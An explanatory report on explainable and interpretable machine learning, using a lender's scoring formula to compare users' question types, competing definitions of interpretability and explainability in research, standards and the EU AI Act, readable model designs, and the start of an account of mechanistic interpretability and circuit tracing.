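# Explainability, Interpretability and Counterfactual Interactivity in Machine Learning

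## What questions do people put to a machine-learning system?

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from past examples instead of following one written by hand. Lenders use such software to score loan applications, and hospitals use it to flag patients at risk. People who build these systems, work with them or are affected by their decisions often want the systems explained. The research field that tries to do this is called interpretable machine learning or explainable AI (XAI). Christoph Molnar, in the *Introduction* to his textbook, treats the two as one field and dates its rapid growth to around 2015.

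People ask different questions about a machine-learning system. Some ask how it works. Others ask why it gave a particular output, or what it would have done if the input had been different. An accurate answer to one of these questions often leaves the others unanswered.

### A lender's model

Suppose a lender wants to judge which applicants are likely to repay. From records of past loans, a learning program arrives at this formula, with income and debt in thousands:

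score = 2 × income + 3 × years in the job − 4 × debt

The lender approves any application that scores 60 or more. The formula is the *model*, and its inputs (income, years in the job and debt) are its *features*. The score and the resulting approval or refusal are the model's *prediction*. Researchers use that word for any output a model gives for a single case, even if it isn't about the future.

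One applicant has an income of 30, 4 years in the job and a debt of 5. The score is 60 + 12 − 20 = 52, and the lender rejects the application. The average applicant, with an income of 35, 5 years in the job and a debt of 4, scores 69.

Anyone can check this model by hand. But a neural network may perform millions of multiplications for one prediction, and as Molnar notes in his chapter *Methods Overview*, no human can follow the exact path from input to output. Such a model is a *black box*, meaning its workings are hidden from people. Secrecy can also hide a model's workings, so even the lender's three-term formula is a black box to an applicant if the lender keeps it confidential.

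### How, why and what if

"How does the model work?" is typically a developer's question. Here the answer is the formula: each extra thousand of income adds 2 points, each year in the job adds 3, and each thousand of debt subtracts 4. This explanation is *global* because it describes the model's behaviour over all inputs, not just for one applicant. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) lists the usual forms of such an answer: the influence of each feature, a set of rules, or a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no tests). For a complex model, developers sometimes have to take these from a simpler model that imitates the original. The simpler model is a *post hoc* explanation, meaning one that a separate method produces after training, without changing the original model.

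The applicant asks a narrower question about why their own application failed. A *local* answer, which explains a single prediction, can compare the applicant's figures with the average. Having 5 thousand less income lowers the score by 10 points, one year less in the job lowers it by 3, and one thousand more debt lowers it by 4. Together these explain the 17-point gap between the average applicant's 69 and this applicant's 52, and low income accounts for most of it.

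Whether a simple formula can explain an individual decision is disputed. *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?* (2024) argues that it cannot, because a coefficient, such as the 2 in front of income, is an average effect over all cases and does not show a mortgage applicant what made the application weak. This is a fair objection to the formula alone, but the explanation can be calculated from the applicant's own figures and something to compare them with. *Methods Overview* describes the calculation, which multiplies each of the applicant's values by its coefficient and subtracts the average effect.

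Another question is "What if my debt were lower?" At a debt of 4 the score is 56 and the lender still refuses, but at 3 the score is 60 and the lender approves. The answer is a new prediction for an input chosen by the person asking. An applicant might ask this to decide whether to pay off a loan before reapplying. An auditor, who checks the model on behalf of a regulator or the public, might ask it about thousands of files, varying one feature at a time to see which decisions change. Neither needs to see the formula, as long as they are allowed to run the model.

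A question like this, in which the applicant chooses the change, is a *counterfactual query*. If the applicant instead asks "what would have got me the loan?", the system chooses the change. It might reply that 2 thousand less debt would have been enough, or 4 thousand more income, which is a *counterfactual explanation*. The two are easy to confuse because both involve altered inputs, but an explanation tells the applicant only about the changes the system selects.

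People in a given role tend to ask certain kinds of questions, but not always. According to *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of methods for explaining language-processing models, end-users and physicians need local explanations, business decision-makers and scientists generally favour global ones, and developers want either, depending on whether they are investigating an unusual case or improving a component. But actual users' questions don't always fit this pattern. Liao and colleagues worked with a team building a system to predict events such as unplanned hospital admissions, and collected 54 questions from nine doctors and research nurses. One participant asked twelve, including why a patient was at risk, what change in care might help, which algorithm produced the predictions and why the team had chosen it. She asked about the algorithm to know when to rely on her own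 clinical experience instead. She had worked extensively with AI, which the researchers found made people's questions broader and more numerous, so she is not a typical clinician. Still, a system designed to answer only questions about individual patients would not have met her needs.

This report uses one term for each of the three questions. *Interpretability* is the degree to which a person, usually an expert, can understand how a model works. *Explainability* is the degree to which a person, often a lay user, can learn why a model gave a particular output. *Interactivity* is a person's ability to ask a system further questions, especially what-if questions, and get answers that depend on what the person asked. Many authors use these terms differently, and the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) observes that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability,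 and vice versa.

### From phone software to question banks

Sorting explanations by the question they answer is older than the present field. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, trace the practice to the knowledge-based systems of early AI and to work on ordinary software, where Silveira and colleagues classified users' questions to design better help systems. The closest precursor to today's lists of questions comes from research on context-aware software, which adapts to sensor readings about its user's situation. Brian Lim and Anind Dey gathered the questions people asked about such software and sorted them into types. In a 2009 experiment with Daniel Avrahami, they compared how well different types of answer helped people understand a system.

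*Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application* (Lim and Dey, 2011) applies these question types in Laksa, a prototype that shares a person's availability with friends, family and colleagues. Laksa rates the person as available, semi-available or unavailable based on six factors: who is asking, and the person's location, motion, surrounding sound, phone ringer setting and calendar. Users can ask about a rating by picking a question from a menu. The underlying toolkit generates answers to eight types of question, all of which also apply to the lender.

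| Type | What the user wants to know | The lender's case |
|---|---|---|
| What | The current value | Refusal, with a score of 52 |
| Why | Why the system arrived at this value | Income, years in the job and debt are all worse than average |
| Why not | Why it did not arrive at another value | 52 is 8 points short of approval |
| How to | When it would arrive at a given value | It approves whenever the score reaches 60 |
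| What if | What the value would be under other conditions | With a debt of 3, approval |
| Inputs | Which details affect the value | Income, years in the job, debt |
| Outputs | Which other values are possible | Approval |
| Certainty | How confident the system is | The formula gives no such figure |

When a system has only two possible outcomes, "why refusal?" and "why not approval?" are nearly the same question. A third outcome makes them different questions. In Laksa, for example, a colleague might accept that someone is not fully available but still wonder why the rating is "unavailable" rather than "semi-available".

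Unlike the other types, a what-if question requires the user to do something. Laksa presents an editable list of the current input values, the user changes some of them, and the application displays the resulting rating. Lim and Dey offered this only for the overall availability rating. They left it out for sound recognition because users could not meaningfully alter an input such as the entropy of a noise. A what-if question is useful only if the user understands the inputs and can imagine them having different values. The lender's three features easily meet that condition, but the individual pixels of an X-ray would not.

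Liao and colleagues started instead from existing explanation methods and worked out which user questions each could answer. They kept *how*, *why*, *why not* and *what if* from Lim and Dey, and added two more based on the available methods. With *how to be that*, users ask what would have to change for this case to get a different prediction, usually with as little change as possible. With *how to still be this*, they ask how much could change without altering the prediction. For example, the average applicant, at 69 points, could owe as much as 6.25 thousand and still get the loan. Questions about *input*, *output* and *performance* brought the total to nine categories.

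Some labels changed meaning between Lim and Dey's list and the later one. Lim and Dey use "inputs" for the details behind the present result. In the later list, "input" means the data the model learned from, so the lender would have to describe its past loans. Lim and Dey's "how to" concerns the general conditions for an outcome, whereas the later "how to be that" starts from one person's case.

Liao and colleagues then took the list to 20 user-experience and design practitioners at IBM and asked what users of their products wanted to know. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, of which 124 fell under the nine categories. The researchers set aside 22 of the others as too specific to one product and used the remaining 24 to extend the list, adding, for example, questions about how a system changes over time and what technical terms mean.

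Practitioners often ranked *why* and *why not* questions at the top, and users of every product had asked them, typically after a surprising result. Practitioners put performance figures near the bottom. What-if and related questions did not rank high either, with only three examples in all the interviews. This is weak evidence of low demand, because few commercial products offered anything of the kind and people seldom ask for a function they have never seen. One practitioner, who worked on a sales tool, described a method that attributed a poor forecast for a pair of trousers to their boot cut. She objected with a what-if question, "would it be different if it was a skinny cut?"

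### What lay people asked

The IBM practitioners reported on users second-hand. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI, among them job-seekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers. Each heard about one of two systems. One was an algorithm to predict job-seekers' chances, which a company had built for Austria's public employment agency but which never went into service. The other was a wristband that raises an alarm when an elderly wearer falls. Participants had to vote on whether to adopt the system, as if in a small referendum. Beforehand they could question a researcher for half an hour, unaided for the first 15 minutes and then with a shortened copy of the earlier question bank.

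Much of what they asked was missing from that bank. They wanted to know why anyone would deploy the system (18 questions), how deployment would proceed (19), who was responsible for it (4) and whether it was right to use the system at all (9). Another 28 questions were about how the system would fit into existing organisations, including what could be done about a mistake. In the employment case, people also asked what would happen to the conversation between counsellor and job-seeker. They raised costs eight times and misuse twice.

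If the lender's applicant had been in the room, the equivalent questions would have been why the lender scores people at all and where to appeal. No method for analysing the formula can answer them, because only the lender has the answers. The earlier question bank started from what algorithms could explain, which accounts for much of the gap.

Lay people did ask about technical matters, and questions about the system's specifications were the largest group, at 187. However, many of these came up only after participants had read the earlier bank, as did most of the 43 questions about data. Most of the 31 questions about features, by contrast, arose unprompted. All but three of the 31 concerned the employment algorithm, where the features were facts about people such as age, education and nationality. Participants who saw high risks asked about the intentions behind a system, while those who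 saw low risks asked how to operate it.

The novice bank has no category for "why did I get this result?", presumably because nobody in the study had received a result. The closest match is a group of six questions about how the system would handle a particular case, which for several participants meant their own. The bank is therefore better suited to a public debate about whether to adopt a system than to a dispute over one of its decisions, and it is best read as an addition to the earlier list.

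Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, tried the earlier question bank with a different group, 12 art historians using an image-search tool. They added 11 questions, including, again, who is responsible for the system. They also had trouble telling some of the existing questions apart. For example, "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" often matched the same user remark. Conversely, Schmude and colleagues point out that people can use the same question, such as "How often does the system make mistakes?", to ask for quite different information, depending on the person and the moment.

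Question types are useful in practice, but someone still has to work out which type a person has in mind. Recent software is designed to do this automatically. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a conversational system that displays an applicant's profile, an AI prediction and an explanation of that prediction. When the user types a question, a language model checks it against a stored description of what the explanation is meant to convey. If the explanation doesn't answer the question, the system shows one that does.

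## How do researchers and standards bodies use the words?

*Interpretability* and *explainability* have no agreed definitions. Some authors treat them as synonyms. Others distinguish them but disagree about which word covers a model's inner workings and which covers what a lay person needs. If a bank's contract called for an "interpretable" lending model, the supplier could deliver the formula, a list of reasons for each refusal or a plain-language summary, and cite a published definition to support any of them.

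### One meaning for both words

Tim Miller wrote "I equate interpretability with explainability" in a survey of social science research on explanation (quoted in Clinciu and Hastie, 2019, *A Survey of Explainable AI Terminology*). *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) gives his single definition as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". Under that definition, both words apply to the case of the applicant who learns that a low income accounts for most of the gap between their score and the average.

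Other definitions make explainability and interpretability hard to separate without treating them as synonyms. In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim defined interpretability as the "ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Under this definition, any system that explains itself well is interpretable.

Ordinary English doesn't settle whether "explain" and "interpret" are synonyms. Clinciu and Hastie looked the words up in three dictionaries. Longman defines "interpret" as "to explain the meaning of something", which supports treating the words as synonyms. Cambridge defines it as "to decide what the intended meaning of something is", which is what a reader does rather than a speaker. Both senses appear in the technical definitions.

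Using the words as synonyms does little harm if the author also says what people should understand. It causes trouble in documents like the bank's contract, which rely on the word alone to specify this.

### Understandable by design, or explained afterwards

*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) includes definitions of both words by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. She defines an interpretable model as one "constrained in model form so that it is either useful to someone" or consistent with what people know about the subject. Her examples of constraints include monotonicity and additivity, and the lender's formula satisfies both. It is monotonic because more income never lowers the score, and additive because the score is the sum of separate contributions from each feature. Explainable machine learning, by her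 definition, instead relies on "a second (posthoc) model" to explain a black box.

The three-term formula is an interpretable model if the lender uses it to decide loans. If the lender instead uses a neural network, and an analyst fits the same formula to imitate it, the formula is a post hoc explanation of the network and may not match its decisions for some applicants. Rudin objects to post hoc explanations largely for this reason.

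Rudin's distinction depends on whether people can understand the model itself or need a second model to explain it, not on whether they ask *how* or *why*. Anyone who can do the arithmetic can answer both questions from an interpretable model, and analysts can build a second model to answer either. According to Graziani and colleagues, a 2020 survey by Arrieta and colleagues uses the words in much the same way, linking interpretability to models that people can understand as they are and explainability to post hoc explanations of black boxes.

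### How the technology works, or how it reached a result

In a joint technical report on testing AI-based systems, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC, 2020) define interpretability as the "level of understanding how the underlying (AI) technology works". They define explainability as the "level of understanding how the AI-based system came up with a given result".

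In the lender's case, knowing the formula provides interpretability, and knowing the calculation that ended at 52 provides explainability. The ISO/IEC definitions are close to the terminology introduced with the lender's model, but they don't specify who should understand the system. A software tester and an applicant could understand the same calculation to very different degrees.

People who work with these systems often divide the words in a similar way. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists in explaining language-processing software, ten from industry and five from universities, and asked them to define both terms. Ten of the 15 connected explainability with a model's outputs, and common themes were why a model made a particular prediction and how to explain it to the end user. Ten connected interpretability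 with the model's inner workings, regardless of the specific output.

Seven of the 15 nevertheless said that people can use the terms interchangeably. At least two of these seven must also have described explainability as being about outputs, since ten of the 15 did. Practitioners used simpler and more consistent terminology than the academics. These figures are weak evidence about the industry as a whole, because the sample is small and only 14 of the 94 experts the team contacted expressed interest.

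Even "inner workings" is ambiguous. One machine-learning engineer gave understanding "how model's weights are updated" as an example of interpretability. Weights are the numbers a model adjusts during training, like the coefficients in the lender's formula. The engineer's example is therefore about how the program arrived at 2, 3 and −4 from past loans, and someone could know the formula without understanding that process.

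### Mechanism for engineers, meaning for users

Broniatowski reverses part of this usage. His paper, NIST IR 8367, comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but it argues for a position and is not a standard. He defines explanation as the ability to accurately describe the "mechanism, or implementation" behind an output, usually to help someone improve the algorithm. Interpretation is the ability "to contextualize a model's output" by relating it to the system's purpose and to the user's goals, values and preferences. Explanations mainly suit technical staff, while interpretations suit people who must make a decision.

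He illustrates the difference with a car's check-engine light. An explanation might be that the car's software detected irregularities in the fuel flow. For the driver, the interpretation is that the car needs to go to a mechanic. The driver can act on that without knowing anything about fuel flow, but the mechanic needs more detail.

The distinction comes from *fuzzy-trace theory*, a psychological theory of how people remember and use information. According to the theory, people form several mental representations of the same information at once. A *verbatim* representation holds the exact details, such as a score of 52 against a threshold of 60, while a *gist* representation holds the essential meaning, such as "not enough for the loan". Gists can also differ in precision. A categorical gist distinguishes "some" from "none", while an ordinal gist distinguishes "more" from "less". When people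 make a decision, they prefer to rely on the least precise representation that still lets them tell the options apart.

A gist depends on background knowledge, so it is more than a rounded number. Broniatowski imagines a computer scientist comparing programs that sort online accounts into malicious and harmless. Half the accounts are malicious, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. One program is right 52.4% of the time and another 26.7%. A novice would prefer the first. The expert sees that the first does little better than guessing, while the second becomes 73.3% accurate if someone reverses its answers.

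Broniatowski applies the distinction to a case like the lender's, in which an algorithm recommends rejecting a prospective tenant with no rental history. The explanation gives the type of model and its coefficients, and shows that the applicant's probability of success falls below the threshold. The interpretation is that the applicant looks risky because they have no rental history, and from this the applicant also learns what to do about it. For the loan applicant, the explanation would be the sum 60 + 12 − 20 = 52, and the interpretation might be "You owe too much for your income, so pay off some of the debt before you reapply."

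The line between the two is less clear than the check-engine example suggests. Broniatowski also imagines a human landlord giving a causal *explanation* for the same rejection, which is that people without a rental history have no record of paying on time. The landlord's answer relies on the same fact as the interpretation and is just as easy to follow.

An interpretation also involves a value judgement. In another of Broniatowski's examples, a system estimates a 5–10% chance that a patient has a bacterial infection and recommends against antibiotics. The interpretation is that antibiotics would almost certainly not help, could cause side effects and could harm others by promoting resistance. But he accepts that an expert physician with the same figures might prescribe antibiotics as a precaution. Whoever writes the interpretation for the user is responsible for choosing between such readings,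 which they would not have to do if they only listed coefficients.

The theory draws on decades of experiments about how people handle information, especially numbers. There is much less evidence that interpretation and explanation are separate processes when people look at AI output, and Broniatowski calls the data he cites for this preliminary. He also notes that people differ. A developer who knows the lending business may be able to get the meaning directly from the coefficients.

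The table shows which word each usage assigns to three questions about the lender's model, and for whom.

| Usage | How does the model work? | How did it reach this result? | What does the result mean for me? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Either word | Either word | Either word |
| Rudin | Interpretable if the model itself shows it, explainable if a second model does | The same | No separate term |
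| ISO/IEC (2020) | Interpretability, audience not stated | Explainability, audience not stated | No separate term |
| Common view among Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees | Interpretability, a technical matter | Explainability, often for end users | No separate term |
| Broniatowski | Explainability, for technical staff | Explainability, for technical staff | Interpretability, for users |

The reversal is only partial, because ISO/IEC's 2020 definitions and Broniatowski's both use "explainability" for how a system reached a result, but use opposite words for the model's general workings. Broniatowski and the interviewees differ more sharply about the audience. Many of the interviewees associated explanations with end users, while Broniatowski considers explanations better suited to engineers.

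### Attempts to survey the definitions

To reduce the confusion, Clinciu and Hastie compared how authors used the terms transparency, intelligibility, interpretability and explainability. They searched for papers by keyword, then selected by hand those that defined or compared the terms. They don't report how many papers they examined, so their survey shows the variety of definitions but not how common each one is. They concluded that interpreting a model and explaining a system's behaviour are "fundamentally different" activities, and advised researchers to be wary of using the terms interchangeably.

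Graziani and colleagues later compared published definitions and named six papers that equate "interpretable" with "explainable" and eight that distinguish them. They took this as a sign that researchers favour the distinction, but the list is short and they say their review is not exhaustive. They also place Clinciu and Hastie's survey among the papers that equate the terms, despite its warning. Moving it would widen the majority to nine against five, but the misplacement suggests that papers that report other people's definitions as well as their own are hard to classify.

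The same team tried to find a definition that would work outside computer science. They invited 18 experts to an online round table in April 2021 and compiled the terminology of eight fields, including law, ethics, sociology and healthcare research. They started from mathematical logic, where interpreting a theory means translating it into another theory so that every theorem remains valid. By analogy, they call an AI system interpretable if someone can "translate its working principles and outcomes in human-understandable language" without affecting its validity.

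This definition covers both the lender's formula and the individual refusal, so it drops the distinction between *how* and *why*. The team also relaxes it in some cases to allow translations that are only approximately valid. The relaxed definition includes the simpler model that imitates a neural network, which Rudin's definition was meant to exclude.

The round table showed that "transparent", a word many people use to define the other two, has the same problem. Graziani and colleagues compare this to an engineer and a legislator discussing a car's transparency. The engineer would think of the pistons and how the parts combine into an engine, while the legislator would think of what the driver needs to know to start, steer and stop the car.

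*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 articles reporting 121 user studies, selected from a search of eight databases. For each of the terms "explanation", "explainability" and "XAI", it counted the words used in the definitions. The most common words in definitions of explainability were "model", "system", "understand" and "human", which each occurred nine times. "Interpretable" occurred three times in definitions of explainability and five times in definitions of XAI, so some authors still use one term to define the other.

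The most frequent words suggest that the definitions share the aim of helping people understand a system. They are less informative about what people should understand, and word counts can't show whether two authors mean the same thing by "understand". The searches also ended in January 2024.

### Whether agreement has grown

ISO/IEC (2025), a technical specification on explainability and interpretability, drops the neat division of 2020. It acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and adopts "explainability" as an umbrella term, defined as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". A note adds that explainability methods can enable interpretations as well as produce explanations.

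The change is meant to help organisations comply with regulations whichever word the regulations use. The specification also makes the audience part of the definition, which the 2020 report did not. If the lender's formula makes sense to a developer but not to an applicant, the system is explainable only to the developer. The specification keeps "interpretability" in the narrower term *intrinsic interpretability*, which describes a model whose criteria and decision process are intelligible in themselves. This is similar to Rudin's usage.

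Different subcommittees wrote the two documents, one responsible for software engineering and the other for artificial intelligence. ISO/IEC lists both the 2020 report and the newer specification as published, so a company can find support for either usage.

Researchers don't agree on the definitions either. Zhong (2026) wrote in *GFGE* that "no consensus has emerged" and identified three positions. Some researchers hold that the outputs of a model with transparent workings can be explained by default, which makes interpretability a prerequisite for explainability. Others hold that explainable models are always interpretable, but some interpretable models don't provide valid explanations. A third group uses the words interchangeably. Zhong chose the literature selectively and makes no claim about how common each position is, but all three have recent defenders.

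Zhong then adds another pair of definitions. Interpretability is "the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding" from something, whether a model or someone's account of it. Explainability is "the capacity to construct and communicate an account" that aims to make an outcome understandable. On this view, a lender's analyst interprets the formula and explains the refusal in a letter, and the applicant then interprets the letter. The definitions usefully separate what the lender sends from what the applicant understands, since an accurate letter can still confuse its reader. But they assign interpretability to the reader and explainability to the writer, which differs from dividing the words between *how* and *why*.

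### The wording of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses the words "interpretability" and "explainability" without defining either. Its strictest duties concern *high-risk* systems, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the makers of these systems to design them so that deployers, the organisations that use them, can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". When a deployer uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly and adversely affects someone, Article 86 gives that person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

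If the lender had bought its model from a software company, Article 13 would concern the information the company gives the lender. The lender's staff would need to know, for example, what a score of 52 indicates and when not to rely on it. Article 86 would concern what the lender tells the refused applicant. Neither article expressly requires anyone to give the applicant the formula.

Article 13's "interpret" is fairly close to Broniatowski's sense, because it is about using an output properly. Article 86 doesn't fit his terminology, because it entitles the affected person, often a lay person, to an explanation, whereas he reserves explanations mainly for technical staff. A lender that followed his definition would send the applicant a list of coefficients, which would not be "clear and meaningful". The interviewees' usage fits Article 86 better, since their explanations concern particular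 outputs and are often for end users. It fits Article 13 poorly, because "interpret" there has little to do with a model's inner workings.

This may partly explain why industry participants in Dhaini and colleagues' study said they had trouble working out what regulations such as the AI Act require of them. They asked for precise specifications. Zhong points out that the Act's transparency and oversight requirements depend on context and don't call for the same kind of explanation for every output, so a single definition would not have resolved the difficulty.

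Under the Act as adopted, both articles would apply to systems of this kind from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 13, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The date for Article 13 may therefore have changed, and readers who rely on it can check the current text of the Act.

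### Fixing the words or naming the question

Most of the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed wanted common definitions, which they thought would help newcomers and make explainability methods easier to adopt. One data scientist argued that definitions matter especially for models that affect people's lives. Broniatowski hopes that separate definitions will lead to separate tests, so that an organisation could check whether its engineers can trace an output and, separately, whether its users understand what the output means.

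Loose terminology also makes relevant research harder to find. Zhang and colleagues first searched for "explainability" and its variants, then had to search again with words such as "interpretability" to find studies they had missed. A reviewer who skipped the second search could overlook relevant evidence in papers that use the other word.

But attempts to standardize the terms have so far mostly produced more definitions. Broniatowski himself compares interpretability and explainability to properties such as flexibility and resilience, which engineers have been trying to define for two decades. Engineers have found these properties hard to measure in a standard way because they depend so much on context and on the people involved.

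Another approach is to specify which question someone wants answered. Mittelstadt does this in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, after observing that there are no broadly agreed definitions. He places both "How does the model function?" and "How was this output produced?" under interpretability. Questions about how an organisation designed, tested and governs a system belong to transparency, and questions about the records needed to investigate its behaviour belong to traceability. Someone who disagrees with these labels can still understand the questions. His scheme also covers many of the questions that lay people raised in Schmude and colleagues' study, such as who is responsible for the system. Most definitions of interpretability and explainability leave such questions out.

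Under Regulation B, a US credit rule that Broniatowski quotes, a creditor who refuses an application must disclose the principal reasons and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender can do this without deciding whether the disclosure counts as an interpretation or an explanation.

Naming the question still leaves some ambiguity, because an applicant who asks "Why was I refused?" may want the calculation, the main reason or a way to get the loan next time. The bank in the opening example would do better to also specify who the answer is for and what it should contain. Its contract could require the supplier to give auditors the full calculation for every decision, and to tell each refused applicant, in words they can follow, which features lowered their score the most.

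## What does it take to know how a model works?

The lender's three-term formula is about as easy to understand as a model can be. Anyone can do the sum, each number in it has an obvious meaning, and statisticians know how the fitting procedure behaves. A model can have any one of these properties without the others. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls them *simulatability*, *decomposability* and *algorithmic transparency*, respectively. He treats all three as kinds of transparency, meaning some understanding of the model's internal mechanism.

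### Lipton's three senses of transparency

A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The lender's formula is easily simulatable because it needs only three multiplications, an addition, a subtraction and a comparison with 60. People may disagree about what counts as a reasonable time, but Lipton argues that human mental capacity is so limited that their answers can differ by only a few orders of magnitude.

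He also distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed to make one prediction. A decision tree with 1,024 possible endings can reach any of them in ten yes-or-no questions. A clerk could follow one applicant's path in a minute and still have little idea what the tree would predict for other applicants.

*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The lender's formula also meets this condition, because each coefficient is a number of points. If the lender replaced income with "variable 17", a figure bought from a data broker who won't say what it measures, the sum would be just as easy to do, but nobody could say what it meant. This is a counterexample to the claim in the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) that a simulatable model is always decomposable, unless simulating a model requires understanding it as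 well as doing the arithmetic.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution. If the lender used ordinary linear regression, a second analyst with the same loan records would get the same 2, 3 and −4. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for modern neural networks, whose training methods worked well for reasons researchers did not understand.

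Later authors have changed the meaning of the third term, algorithmic transparency. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses it to mean understanding the procedure a model follows to produce an output. Its example is a program that finds the most similar past case and copies its result, so an applicant gets the loan if the most similar past borrower repaid. Anyone who describes a model as algorithmically transparent therefore needs to say whether they mean how it learned or how it runs.

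Researchers can test people on simulatability and decomposability separately. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and other questions about how the formula behaves when one variable changes within a range. For the lender's formula, the first kind might be "What does this applicant score?" and the second "Does the score ever rise as debt goes from 3 to 6?"

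### The same formula with 500 features

Suppose the lender keeps the same form of model but increases its features from 3 to 500. One prediction now takes 500 multiplications, 499 additions or subtractions and a comparison. At five seconds a step, that is 83 minutes of arithmetic for each applicant, assuming no mistakes. A person could finish the calculation but couldn't keep the whole model in mind, so the formula is no longer simulatable in any useful sense. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule-based systems or decision trees are interpretable by nature. A very large model of these kinds can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

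The larger formula is decomposable if all 500 features are plain facts about the applicant, because an expert can then interpret each coefficient. But Lipton points out that linear models often need elaborate features, such as a ratio of two averages over different periods, to match neural networks. Neural networks tend to use raw or lightly processed data, so their inputs may be easier to understand than a linear model's.

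Even a coefficient on a plain fact can mislead, because its value depends on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, a model may associate flu vaccination with higher or lower flu risk, depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Frail people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to fall ill, so without those features vaccination is partly a sign of frailty. Similarly, the lender's coefficient for years in the job could shrink or change sign once the formula also includes age. An expert can think through such effects with three features, but 500 features form 124,750 pairs.

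The formula keeps its algorithmic transparency because the proof of a unique solution works for 500 features as well as for three, as long as the lender has enough past loans and no feature duplicates a combination of the others. But nobody could follow the model's decisions, even though its training would be fully understood.

### Models built to be readable

One remedy is to restrict the form and size of a model before training it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) includes several such models, among them depth-limited decision trees, trees from an algorithm that searches for the smallest adequate tree, and short formulas that a program finds by trying many expressions.

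A *rule list* is a series of if-then rules that the model applies in order. For the lender, a learning program might produce this one:

1. If debt is over 8, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if income is at least 34, approve.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant has at least 6 years in the job and a debt under 3, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

The refused applicant, with an income of 30, 4 years in the job and a debt of 5, reaches the last rule, while the average applicant gets the loan under rule 2. A lending expert can check each rule against experience and would probably object to the first, which refuses someone with a debt of 9 even if their income is 200. The order matters because rule 2 applies only to people whom rule 1 has not refused. To understand the fortieth rule in a long list, a reader has to remember the 39 conditions before it. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* points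 out that people also can't work through a very large number of rules in their heads, even when each rule is simple.

An *additive model* keeps the lender's sum but replaces each coefficient with a curve. The score is one function of income, plus one of years in the job, plus one of debt. Points for years in the job might rise steeply at first and level off after ten years. An expert can look at the curves one at a time and ask, for example, why the points for income dip between 40 and 45, which may only reflect a shortage of past loans in that range. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) describes generalized additive models as mostly decomposable because they leave out interactions between features. But if debt is more dangerous for people who have just started a job, separate curves for debt and job length can't represent that.

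*Concept bottleneck models* are for inputs whose individual numbers mean little to a person, such as the pixel values of an X-ray. One part of the model, usually a neural network, estimates concepts that the designers chose in advance. For a knee X-ray, these might include bone spurs and a narrowed joint. A second part, often a linear formula, predicts the severity of arthritis from those estimates alone. A radiologist can compare each estimate with the image, correct a wrong one and see what the model then predicts.

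The radiologist still can't see how the network arrived at its estimates. If the network gives bone spurs a value of 0.62 instead of a plain yes or no, the decimals can also carry other information about the image, which the second part may learn to use. Designers also need training images that people have labelled with every concept, and the labelling can be expensive.

Such restrictions can reduce accuracy. Lipton warns that the short-term aim of winning doctors' trust with transparent models might conflict with the longer-term aim of improving health care. He wants people who give up predictive power for transparency to justify the choice, though he doesn't reject transparency itself.

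### Finding the mechanism inside a neural network

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to reverse-engineer the internal computations of a trained network. Much of this research concerns language models, which process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. A typical model has many layers, and most layers have two parts. *Attention* moves information between token positions, and a *multi-layer perceptron* (MLP) processes the information at each position with a large set of units called neurons. A neuron's output on a given text is a number called its *activation*.

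Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain a model neuron by neuron. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept across many of them. Researchers have therefore looked instead for internal patterns that each stand for a concept. They call these patterns *features*, a different use of the word from the lender's features, which are inputs.

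Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, find features by training a second network to reproduce the outputs of the original model's MLPs. The training penalises both differences from the original outputs and having many features active at once. The second penalty favours features that respond to something specific. The team, at Anthropic, applied the method to the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their largest version had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. Researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it and judging what the passages have in common.

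Next the researchers trace how features affect one another by drawing an *attribution graph* for a single prompt. Each point in the graph is an active feature, and each arrow is the effect of one feature on another. The effect equals the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection, and the effects arriving at a feature add up to its input. This is the same arithmetic as in the lender's formula, where an income of 30 multiplied by 2 adds 60 points. The arithmetic works only because the researchers hold some parts of the model, including the attention patterns, fixed at their values for that prompt. A graph for another prompt could look quite different.

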